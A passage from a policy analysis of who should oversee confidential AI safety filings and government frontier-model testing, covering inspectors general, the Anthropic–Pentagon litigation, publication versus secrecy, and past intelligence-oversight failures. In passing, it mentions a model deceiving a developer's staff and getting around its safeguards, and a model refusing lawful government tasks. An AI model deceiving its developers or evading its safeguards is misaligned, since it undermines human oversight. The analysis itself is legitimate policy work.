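The FBI's counterterrorism work became harder for GAO to audit after the government reclassified it as intelligence. AI testing could become harder to audit in a similar way. GAO has a strong claim to CAISI's records while CAISI tests models as part of a civilian standards agency. If the President designated the NSA's tests as foreign intelligence activities, GAO could still request the results but could not sue for them.

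### Who inspects the federal holders of AI filings

Several inspectors general cover different parts of the federal testing arrangements:

- The Commerce Department's inspector general covers CAISSI. The Commerce Department said before the unit's renaming that it would continue to operate within NIST, and Commerce OIG (2026) has authority over all the department's programmes and operations.
- The Treasury's inspector general covers its part of the scheme. A separate Treasury inspector deals with tax administration.
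- The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general covers CISA, which belongs to that department.
- The NSA has its own inspector general. The Defense Department's inspector general can also examine it because the NSA is part of that department, and the Intelligence Community's inspector general can review it in coordination with the NSA's inspector.

No single inspector general covers the whole scheme. If the NSA found a dangerous capability and the Treasury failed to act on it, each inspector general would have a right to only one department's files. An inspector general may ask another agency for information, but that agency has to provide it only as far as is practicable and its own legal restrictions allow. Other relevant records may be in an office that has no inspector general, because CAISSI reports informally to the White House, according to PBS News.

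Commerce OIG does not appear to have made CAISSI, the AI testing unit, a priority. Its *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026), issued in March, included audits of NIST's manufacturing awards and semiconductor payments but none of CAISSI. The office expected to add projects during the year, but in early November none of the twelve newest entries on its list of reports and audits concerned CAISSI. The plan also shows that the auditors are spread thin, averaging 29 reports a year since fiscal year 2023 for a department with 13 bureaus and more than 40,000 employees.

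### Compliance and technical judgement

Sceptics object that inspectors general are good at checking whether officials followed procedure but poorly equipped to tell whether they judged a dangerous model correctly. Recent AI audits give them some support, because an agency could satisfy the inspectors in both of the following cases and still misread a test result. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the Treasury's tax inspector found inconsistencies in how the Internal Revenue Service tracks its procedures for evaluating data quality checks in high-impact AI models. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses.

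Procedural checks can still catch much of the misconduct that secrecy makes possible. An auditor does not need to understand how a model works to establish when a warning arrived, who opened it, and whether anyone recorded a decision. Poor records can themselves be a serious finding. Commerce OIG found that another part of the department had allocated broadband money properly but had not kept enough documentation to fully support its decisions. If CAISSI kept equally poor records of why it cleared a model, nobody could later establish whether the decision had been reasonable.

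Inspectors general have also taken on more technical subjects. Commerce OIG audited NIST's national database of software vulnerabilities and found gaps in planning, processing and coordination, according to *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management* (Smith, 2026). The findings concern management, but a growing backlog of unprocessed vulnerabilities is also a security problem.

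An inspector general who needs scientific judgement can recruit specialists, pay consultants by the day, or contract with public agencies and private organisations for studies. The law limits consultants' daily pay, which could make it hard to compete with AI companies for them. Finding independent experts may be even harder, because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model work for its developer, a competitor or the agency under review. An inspector general who used these experts would need a conflict-of-interest rule at least as strict as the one Illinois wrote for developers' private auditors.

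## The case for judges

Supporters of judicial oversight point to judges' power and independence. A judge can order an agency to stop breaking the law, and officials who disobey risk contempt of court, whereas an inspector general generally makes recommendations. Federal judges serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, and Congress cannot cut their pay. They do not run the agency's programmes, so they lose nothing by finding that its staff conducted a test badly.

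A lawsuit also gives opposing lawyers a motive to look for gaps in the agency's account, whereas legislators may accept a vague briefing because they have other business. The judge must then give reasons, usually in public, and a higher court can correct the ruling. Nearly 150 former judges defended this role in March 2026, when they backed Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon. They told the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, that judges should not simply defer whenever the executive invokes national security, according to *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference* (Foretek, 2026).

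### Routes into court

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a developer harmed by an agency's final action can ask a federal court to set it aside as arbitrary or unlawful. A company that had to suspend a model could sue, and it would know exactly what it had told the agency. Executive Order 14409 creates no enforceable rights, but the company could still rely on a statute or the Constitution. A test result alone might not count as final action because it does not change anyone's legal position. Developers also have little reason to sue an agency for being too lenient with them.

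Anyone can request records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if a federal agency refuses. The requester does not have to show any harm beyond the refusal, and the agency must justify what it withholds. Exemptions for classified material and confidential commercial information would cover much of what developers file, but the agency normally has to describe the documents it withholds, which could reveal that a filing exists. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued over the unpublished federal testing framework. In California, New York and Illinois, a requester could dispute little more than whether a document fits the exemption for AI filings.

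Whistleblower cases are usually about punishment for speaking up. California's SB 53 lets certain safety staff at developers sue over retaliation, and a court hearing such a case might have to examine the warning that prompted the retaliation. Most federal civil servants, including those at CAISSI, must take a retaliation claim through administrative bodies before going to court. NSA employees fall outside that system and must rely mainly on procedures inside the executive branch.

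California's attorney general can also sue a developer for up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including a failure to report a critical safety incident. If the developer argued that it had reported the incident on time, the Office of Emergency Services might have to produce its own records. But the office would not be the defendant, and the state's lawyers would have no obvious reason to draw attention to the office's mistakes.

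### Handling secret evidence

Judges have several ways to deal with evidence that one side wants to keep secret, and some leave the other side much better able to answer than others:

- A protective order lets opposing lawyers read sensitive documents but limits what they may do with them. Courts use these orders routinely for trade secrets. The lawyers can answer the evidence, though the judge may forbid them to show it to their client.
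- Cleared counsel are lawyers with security clearances who may read classified evidence. They can answer it in court but usually cannot discuss it with their client. In a dispute over an AI test, the client's engineers might be the only people able to spot the flaw.
- In camera review, the judge's private reading of the documents, leaves the other side to argue from whatever description the agency provides.
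- In an ex parte submission, the government gives the judge evidence or arguments that the other side does not see, so nobody can point out an error in them. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a company facing a presidential national-security order was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence.
- The state secrets privilege removes evidence from a case entirely. The head of the department must claim it formally, and if the judge agrees, neither side can use the material. The judge may have to dismiss a case that cannot go on without it.

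The state secrets privilege is the least precise of these tools, and the case that established its modern form illustrates the risk of using it. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the plane had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. Relatives who obtained the declassified report decades later said it described negligence and contained no military secrets.

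A developer that sues over its own filing already knows what the filing contains. The evidence hidden from it would more likely be the agency's analysis, such as how officials scored a model on the classified cyber test. A protective order would be little help if the executive branch refused to give the developer's lawyers security clearances.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Two lawsuits that Anthropic filed on 9 March 2026 show what happens when a developer challenges a national-security judgement about its models, though they arose from a contract dispute rather than a confidential filing. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to drop its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth,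 the Secretary of War, announced the same day that the company was a supply-chain risk.

Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March under two statutes. Both require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but they define the risk differently:

- Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, the Secretary may exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them.
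- Under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 procurement law, the head of an agency may exclude a supplier of information technology because of the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" its products. The supplier has 60 days to challenge the exclusion, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear the challenge.

Section 3252 also bars federal courts from reviewing action taken "under such authority" if the government limits disclosure of its determination, so secrecy could prevent judicial oversight. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the bar might protect only the decision to limit disclosure, and Anthropic had other ways around it.

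Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the section 3252 case and temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. On 27 August, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had acted arbitrarily and exceeded his powers under section 3252. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

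Lin reached these conclusions largely by comparing the government's claims with its own documents. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The government later backed away from the memorandum's claim about possible "backdoors", and it did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the memorandum's author told Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

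The order also shows what a judge can add to congressional oversight. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to notify several committees, and Hegseth did. Lin noted that neither his letters to them nor anything else in the record described the less intrusive measures he had considered. That omission became evidence against the designation only after a lawsuit brought it before a judge.

On 25 September 2026, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion under section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had sometimes stopped the model from performing tasks that government users requested. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform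 as needed.

The two courts gave different weight to the fact that Anthropic could not change a deployed model. Lin noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new Claude model before approving it for use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the opinion at length, the majority answered that the Pentagon would need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. The majority also held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that words such as "sabotage" limit the statute to subversive and deceptive acts, so it does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

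The majority also rejected the free speech claim that had succeeded in California. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it work, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin had drawn the opposite inference from much the same timeline, partly because the Pentagon had complained in its memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

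Neither case appears to have depended on secret evidence. Lin cited the government's memorandum, emails and letters openly, and the D.C. Circuit's account of Claude drew on an appendix that Anthropic had filed publicly. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* marks no filing as sealed or classified, although its last entry dates from 26 August. The law governing the D.C. Circuit case allows the government to submit classified evidence ex parte, but these rulings give little indication of how either court would have handled a classified test that Anthropic could not see.

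Anthropic still had to sue before it saw some of the papers. According to its brief (Anthropic, 2026), it received one 3 March determination on 19 March, ten days after it sued. Bot Mutiny reported that the D.C. Circuit treated any failure to give earlier notice as harmless because the company later received the supporting material and failed to persuade Hegseth to reconsider.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because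 it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the section 4713 exclusion stands despite Anthropic's victory in California.

### Cases that nobody brings

Anthropic could sue because the Pentagon had notified it of an action that cost it business. An agency that shelves a warning may injure nobody at first. To bring a federal case, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. A developer whose incident report goes unread has no such injury. A citizen who suspects that an agency is ignoring reports has only a general grievance, which federal courts will not hear. Section 4713 is narrower still, since only a party that receives notice of an exclusion can petition the D.C. Circuit.

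Secrecy can also hide the evidence a plaintiff needs to establish standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government would intercept their communications. The Supreme Court dismissed their case by five to four because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending". The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which is secret, reviews some surveillance without waiting for a challenger, but no equivalent court examines AI filings.

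Even a plaintiff with standing may find that the agency has broken no enforceable duty. Federal courts can compel an agency to take a specific action that the law requires, but they generally cannot tell officials how to use their discretion. California's courts follow a similar rule but are more willing to let members of the public enforce a public duty. A judge there might order the Office of Emergency Services to review an incident report, but not to pass it on.

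If the ignored danger later hurt someone, the victim could sue the developer. Suing a federal agency for damages would be harder, because the government has kept its immunity from claims over officials' discretionary policy judgements.

### Deference and delay

Lin described the usual test in court as whether the evidence "permitted the agency to make the decision it did". The judge does not decide afresh whether a model is dangerous, so an agency can pass the test with a decision the judge thinks is mistaken.

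Many judges are more cautious in national security cases. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned at the D.C. Circuit hearing whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". If judges defer to the agency because a model is unpredictable, they may give little technical scrutiny to the decisions that most need it.

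The argument for deference is respectable, because judges do not have to run a military operation with a tool that might refuse an instruction. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit.

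Courts can move quickly when a judge thinks the harm is urgent. Judge Lin blocked the government's actions 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion on 8 April, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and its reluctance to manage military purchasing during a conflict. It expedited the case but took 200 days from petition to judgment. Anthropic had announced a new model, Mythos, within the first month of that period.

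## The case for publishing instead, and the case for telling fewer people

Legislators, inspectors general and judges can read confidential information that they are not allowed to disclose. Some critics think this restriction makes them weak overseers, and want agencies to publish much more. Others think too many people already have access, and would limit confidential filings to a small group of executive officials.

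### What a silent overseer cannot do

A senator who learns in a closed briefing that an agency shelved a warning cannot tell voters about it or ask independent engineers how serious it was. The briefing may even help the agency, because officials can later tell critics that they informed Congress.

Publication would let many more people look for problems. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a working group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom argued that policy should often favour disclosure to the public. The group reasoned that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is causing harm, and that governments have limited resources to detect it themselves.

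Tobacco was one of its main historical examples. The companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they spent decades telling the public that the science was uncertain. Lawsuits eventually exposed the evidence, and in 1998 the four largest companies agreed to a settlement that cost an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. The example is good evidence against letting an industry keep its risk research to itself, but weaker evidence for publishing confidential filings, because the government already has those and might act on them without public pressure.

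The working group did not want to publish everything. It suggested different treatment for different kinds of information:

- Developers could describe a model's general risks publicly, especially if researchers had already demonstrated the same risks in other models.
- Details of a specific vulnerability should go first to the people able to fix it.
- Developers could publish information that their competitors already know at little commercial cost.
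- Sensitive commercial information could go to the government alone, as long as the government kept it secure.

The group accepted that incident reports might need to stay confidential, but thought agencies could share anonymised findings with other developers. SB 53, which California passed three months later, takes a similar approach, in that developers publish their safety frameworks while the state keeps incident reports confidential.

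### Redacted, aggregated and delayed versions

A redacted report could show when a warning arrived and what the agency decided, while leaving out how the model got around its safeguards. Senators similarly asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its standards for restricting AI models, with a classified annex if necessary, in the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

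The agency usually decides what to redact, and it may remove its own mistakes along with the developer's secrets. Publication therefore still requires someone independent, whether an inspector general, a judge or a cleared committee, to compare the redacted version with the original.

Aggregate figures are safer to publish but less informative. If a state announces that it received three incident reports last year, the public can't tell from that number whether officials dealt with them properly. The state could instead publish how many reports it investigated, passed to another agency or closed without action, which would reveal more about its own conduct without describing any model. But there are so few frontier developers that readers might still guess which company a figure referred to.

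Delayed release protects information while it is most dangerous, but the public may learn of a decision too late to influence it. Justin Hendrix, who edits the news site Tech Policy Press, made this point to a federal court in support of Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the federal testing framework (*Declaration of Justin Hendrix*, 2026). He said that developers were already taking new models through the government's review and that Congress was about to debate a related law, so records that arrived months later would be of little use to his readers.

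Delaying publication does less damage if the aim is to deter misconduct, because an official who expects the file to become public in two years still has a reason to handle it properly. But a frontier model may have been on sale for most of those two years, and publication would then explain the harm to the people affected too late to prevent it.

### The coalition letter

Twenty-eight organisations asked President Trump on 9 September 2026 to publish the framework for testing frontier models before their release. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) included the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, the consumer group Public Citizen, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have good reason to withhold parts of the framework,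 but said it had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also wanted Congress to have full access while it considered AI legislation.

The coalition was asking for the rules of the review. These are much easier to publish than the filings developers make under them, because they need not contain any company's test results. As The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* pointed out, an attacker gains little from knowing who conducts a review and how long it takes. Public rules would also help outsiders judge whether officials had followed them, even if the filings stayed secret.

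The signatories' most distinctive argument was that if the government shares the framework only with the largest AI companies, it may "entrench the use of models created by the largest AI labs". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions. A company that does not know what reviewers will ask for may have to delay its model's release because it could not prepare during development.

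The large companies also had a chance to shape the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But their advantage is limited because officials did not let companies scan or photograph the final version at a meeting in early August. This left them relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

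The argument is less convincing for open-source developers. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing sources, that the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their developers may lose influence over policy, but they do not have to prepare for the review. The secrecy most clearly disadvantages a small company with a powerful closed model. No such company appears to have shown publicly that it lost business as a result, and Hendrix said that without the documents he could not investigate whether officials had favoured anyone.

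Secret rules may also reduce cooperation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described industry worries that companies would not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. If that happened, secrecy meant to protect companies' filings would reduce the number the government received.

### The case for a small circle

Supporters of tighter secrecy argue first that the information is dangerous. A test result might reveal that a model can break into a widely used type of banking software, and criminals could exploit that before the banks fixed it. Details of the test could also show adversaries which abilities the government does not check for, or let a developer train a model to score well on the exact questions. This is presumably why Executive Order 14409 made the benchmarking process classified and required protection against insider risks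 when developers give the government access to their models.

The government gave its reasons for keeping the framework secret on 30 October 2026, when the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to Protect Democracy's request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised its four main grounds:

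- Disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".
- A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects some of the records.
- The government drew up its lists of trusted partners, the organisations that get early access to a model, from confidential customer lists.
- The records include presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice.

The first three grounds concern harm to the country or to companies. The fourth mainly protects officials, and covers their discussion of whether they had legal authority for the framework. Under the Freedom of Information Act, any of the four can justify refusing a member of the public, but not Congress. Excluding legislators and auditors as well requires a further argument, usually that every additional reader might leak.

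If each of *n* readers independently has a probability *p* of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. If *p* is 1 per cent, that chance is about 8 per cent with eight readers and almost 40 per cent with fifty. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the risk does grow quickly as readers are added to a small group.

Adding overseers raises the risk of a leak proportionally less when many people have already read the document. If 200 people at the developer and the agency have seen a filing, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it, adding eight overseers raises the total risk from 18.1 to 18.8 per cent. In practice, some readers are much riskier than others, and hackers can steal a file from a badly protected computer however few people are allowed to open it. The case for excluding overseers is therefore strongest for material that only a handful of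 officials have seen, such as the details of an unrepaired vulnerability, and weak for a routine risk summary that passes through several offices.

If the same few officials read a warning, decide to ignore it and control all the records, nobody else is in a position to object, and better security cannot solve that problem. Voters cannot hold a president responsible for a decision they never hear about, and the president may not hear about it either. Supporters of a small circle could argue that these officials answer to an elected president, but this secrecy weakens that argument.

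### Would developers become less candid?

The candour argument for secrecy is about what developers choose to write down. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) described what might hold them back at a time when most American reporting on AI safety was voluntary. Their fears included bad publicity, lawsuits and losing trade secrets to rivals, and a company might hesitate to take these risks unless its competitors did the same. Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so it partly reflects a developer's perspective.

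Fear of liability could affect testing as well as the wording of reports. Kolt and colleagues warned that a legal duty to disclose safety tests might discourage some developers from testing rigorously. Overseers who can uncover a warning that an agency buried would still have no way to learn what the missing tests would have shown.

However, the remedies they proposed do not require limiting the information to a few readers. They wanted government bodies, other participating developers and independent experts to receive information about risks and incidents, but only the government to learn how a company had built its model. Companies could report anonymously to their competitors, though the government would know which company had filed each report. A legal "safe harbor" would protect companies from liability for what they disclosed.

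### Confidential reporting in aviation

American aviation has tested the candour argument for fifty years. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national programme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA collect the reports instead.

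NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It relies on three protections:

1. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report, a process called de-identification.
2. NASA cannot punish anyone for breaking aviation rules, and the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except those about accidents and crimes.
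3. The FAA waives the penalty for many accidental violations if the person reported the event promptly.

The volume of reports is good evidence that people will admit mistakes if they trust the recipient. It cannot show how many mistakes go unreported, because filing is voluntary. It also does not separate the effect of confidentiality from that of the waived penalties.

The system is also weak evidence for keeping the contents of reports secret. NASA puts de-identified reports in a database that anyone can search, so the public can read what went wrong without learning which pilots were involved. Congress and auditors can likewise examine how NASA runs the programme without learning who made a mistake.

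AI developers' reports would be harder to de-identify than airline pilots' reports. There are many thousands of pilots, but only a few companies build frontier models, and Kolt and colleagues noted that readers might recognise a developer from the tests it describes. The agency receiving a warning also needs to know which company to call, so anonymity might work for lessons the agency shares more widely, but not for the original filing.

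The other two protections are also incomplete in AI law. Like NASA, the Commerce Department's testing unit has no power to punish the companies whose models it tests. But the attorneys general of California and Illinois can enforce the law against developers, and the Illinois attorney general also receives the incident reports. A company could reasonably fear an attorney general more than a legislator or auditor who is examining the agency's work. Lawmakers could reduce that fear by barring overseers from using an honest filing against the company that made it.

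Aviation also treats accidents differently from near misses. When a plane crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its findings. If the government followed this approach for AI, it would keep a developer's report confidential if a model had deceived the developer's staff without hurting anyone, but would publish an account of an incident in which people died. The American state laws keep both kinds of report confidential.

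Confidentiality does not guarantee honest reporting. The California working group cited evidence that many people fail to report adverse reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it. It concluded that reporting works better if everyone involved wants to reduce the risk, or if the law offers an incentive such as a safe harbour. An AI developer wants to know how to prevent dangerous malfunctions, but it may not want to tell a regulator about one in its most profitable model.

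### The factual questions behind the disagreement

The choice between committees, inspectors and auditors, judges, publication and a small circle depends partly on values, such as how much risk a country should accept for the sake of open government. It also depends on six questions of fact:

- **Do agencies tell overseers what the law requires?** If they do, committees and inspectors can work mostly in secret. If they often hold information back, the case for publication is stronger.
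- **Can a judge who hears only the government's side find its mistakes?** A court could then oversee secret AI tests even when the developer cannot see the evidence.
- **Can overseers understand technical filings?** If legislators and their staff cannot, they will need outside experts, and either those experts need clearances or the agency must publish enough for them to work with.
- **Who actually leaks or loses secrets?** Excluding overseers makes sense only if they add noticeably to the risk from agency staff, contractors and hackers.
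- **What makes developers less candid?** If they mainly fear penalties and publicity, a cleared auditor should do little harm. If they fear any additional reader, even secret oversight has a cost.
- **Does publication change what agencies do?** Redacted reports and yearly totals are useful only if outsiders can learn enough from them to make an agency correct its mistakes.

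## Whether overseers are told what the law entitles them to know

Since 2001, American agencies have repeatedly withheld information that the law appeared to entitle overseers to see. The agencies argued about which legislators had to be told, how much detail was enough and how long a review could take, but they seldom denied that they had a legal duty.

The public record cannot show how often agencies fail to tell overseers what the law entitles them to know. Agencies send the intelligence committees a great deal of secret material without dispute, and outsiders cannot count failures that were never discovered. But the known cases do show how these failures happen and what helped the overseers who eventually got the files.

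### Warrantless surveillance, 2001–05

In the weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept international communications of people in the United States without a court order if it had a reasonable basis to conclude that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days. The public learned of it from the New York Times in December 2005.

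Some members of Congress knew about the programme before the newspaper's story. White House officials and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed the four senior members of the intelligence committees on 25 October 2001, according to the Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). By January 2007 the NSA had given about 49 briefings to members and staff, but only 17 came before the story. The rate rose from roughly one every three months before the leak to more than two a month after it. Hayden said that nobody at the briefings ever suggested stopping the programme.

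The law required the President to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", but allowed him to tell only eight leaders about covert actions. In January 2006 the Congressional Research Service concluded that such limited briefings appeared inconsistent with the law if the surveillance was not a covert action. The administration could point to the statute's "due regard" clause, which covers exceptionally sensitive matters and has no precise limit.

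Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing on 17 July 2003 and wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day. "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities," he wrote (CBS News, *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*). He noted that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer. He also complained that security restrictions kept him from consulting staff or counsel (Media Matters, 2006). He put a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices.

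Republicans disputed his account. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Pat Roberts, the committee's chairman, said he was "puzzled" by the letter and challenged the claim that Rockefeller had been deeply concerned. According to The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*, Cheney later called it "a bit of a CYA letter", meaning that Rockefeller had written it to protect himself, and said that congressional leaders had not objected when he briefed them.

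Other Democrats questioned how much officials had told them. Bob Graham, who led the Senate committee in 2001, remembered a "fairly mechanical" briefing on changes in international surveillance, with no mention of spying on individuals in the United States. Tom Daschle and Harry Reid, who each led the Senate Democrats, said officials had left out important details. Nancy Pelosi's spokeswoman said Pelosi had raised concerns in a classified letter. A written notice like the one the law requires for covert actions would have settled much of this disagreement.

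The dispute did not divide entirely along party lines. In June 2006 Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, complained to Cheney that the administration's position on the programme "denigrates the constitutional authority and responsibility of the Congress" (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2006).

The White House also restricted access inside the executive branch. Until May 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that interprets the law for the executive, who advised on the programme. His successors, Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, found that his memoranda did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing, so they could not show that those activities were legal.

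In March 2004 Justice Department officials told the White House that certain activities in the programme should stop. The White House disagreed and renewed the programme without the department's approval. It agreed to changes only after senior officials considered resigning. The department's inspector general later concluded that the White House had told too few people at the department about the programme for them to review its legality properly at the start.

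Goldsmith and Philbin succeeded because they could compare a legal opinion with the operation it was supposed to cover. Rockefeller held a higher office but could not make that comparison or ask an expert to make it for him.

In 2008, Congress eventually passed a law requiring the inspectors general of five agencies to conduct a full review. They interviewed about 200 people and examined thousands of documents. Five former senior officials, including Yoo and former Attorney General John Ashcroft, declined interviews or did not respond. As a result, the inspectors general could not determine whether Ashcroft had fully understood the advice Yoo was giving the White House.

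The committees received the classified findings in 2009. The public got a partly declassified version of the Justice Department inspector general's report only after the New York Times sued, according to the office's *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Partially Declassified Version*.

### The CIA interrogation inquiry

After 2001 the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons and used waterboarding and other brutal methods on some of them. It briefed the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, but other members first heard about the programme in September 2006, hours before President Bush announced it on television.

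By then the CIA had destroyed important evidence. In November 2005 the head of its clandestine service, Jose Rodriguez, ordered the destruction of 92 videotapes of two detainees' interrogations. The New York Times revealed this in December 2007. Hayden, who had become the CIA's director, told the Senate committee that written cables described the sessions adequately, and he let its staff read them. The staff reported in early 2009 that the CIA had treated detainees far more harshly than it had told the committee. The committee then voted 14 to 1 for a full inquiry. A federal prosecutor later declined to charge anyone over the tapes.

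The committee's staff worked in a facility the CIA controlled, on a computer network called RDINet that the agency installed there in June 2009. CIA personnel reviewed each document before putting it on a drive for the Senate staff, who eventually received more than six million pages. According to the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, in 2010 the CIA also removed about 900 documents or pages that the staff had already been able to see.

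The staff also found drafts of an internal CIA review that, Feinstein said, supported some of their findings. The CIA considered the review privileged and suspected the staff had obtained it improperly. CIA employees searched the committee's side of the network in January 2014. In a letter quoted in VICE News' *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate*, the agency's director, John Brennan, called this a "limited search for CIA privileged documents". He insisted for months that the CIA had little to be ashamed of, according to PBS NewsHour's *Senate demands public accounting from John Brennan over CIA spying* (2014).

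His own inspector general contradicted him in July. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) contains four main findings:

- Two CIA lawyers and three information technology staff had improperly accessed the drives of the committee's Democratic staff, or caused others to do so.
- The CIA had relied on inaccurate information when it told the Justice Department that Senate staff might have committed a crime.
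- CIA security officers ran a keyword search of the Democratic staff's emails on the network and read some of them. Brennan had already ordered a halt to the agency's review, but the officers did not know that.
- The three technology staff were not candid when the inspector's office interviewed them.

The inspector general did not examine the Senate staff's conduct, so the investigation did not resolve the CIA's complaint about them. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation into either side, and a CIA review board recommended no discipline for the five employees.

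The committee had adopted its report in December 2012 by nine votes to six. The report concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information about how it treated detainees and what the interrogations had achieved. The CIA admitted mistakes but denied deliberately misleading anyone, and maintained that the programme had produced useful intelligence. Most of the committee's Republicans rejected the report, partly because the staff had not interviewed the officials involved.

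In December 2014 the committee published a redacted summary of about 500 pages. The full report, which is more than 6,700 pages long, has stayed secret. The committee's next chair, Richard Burr, asked the executive to return its copies. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the report belonged to Congress and was therefore not subject to the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies began returning their copies in 2017, although President Obama had put one in his presidential archive.

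The inquiry still helped bring about a 2015 law that restricted all agencies to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. Legislators had obtained the CIA's own records, which showed that years of briefings had misled them. But the law came nine years after the full committee's first briefing, long after the CIA had stopped using the harshest methods.

### The fight over "all records"

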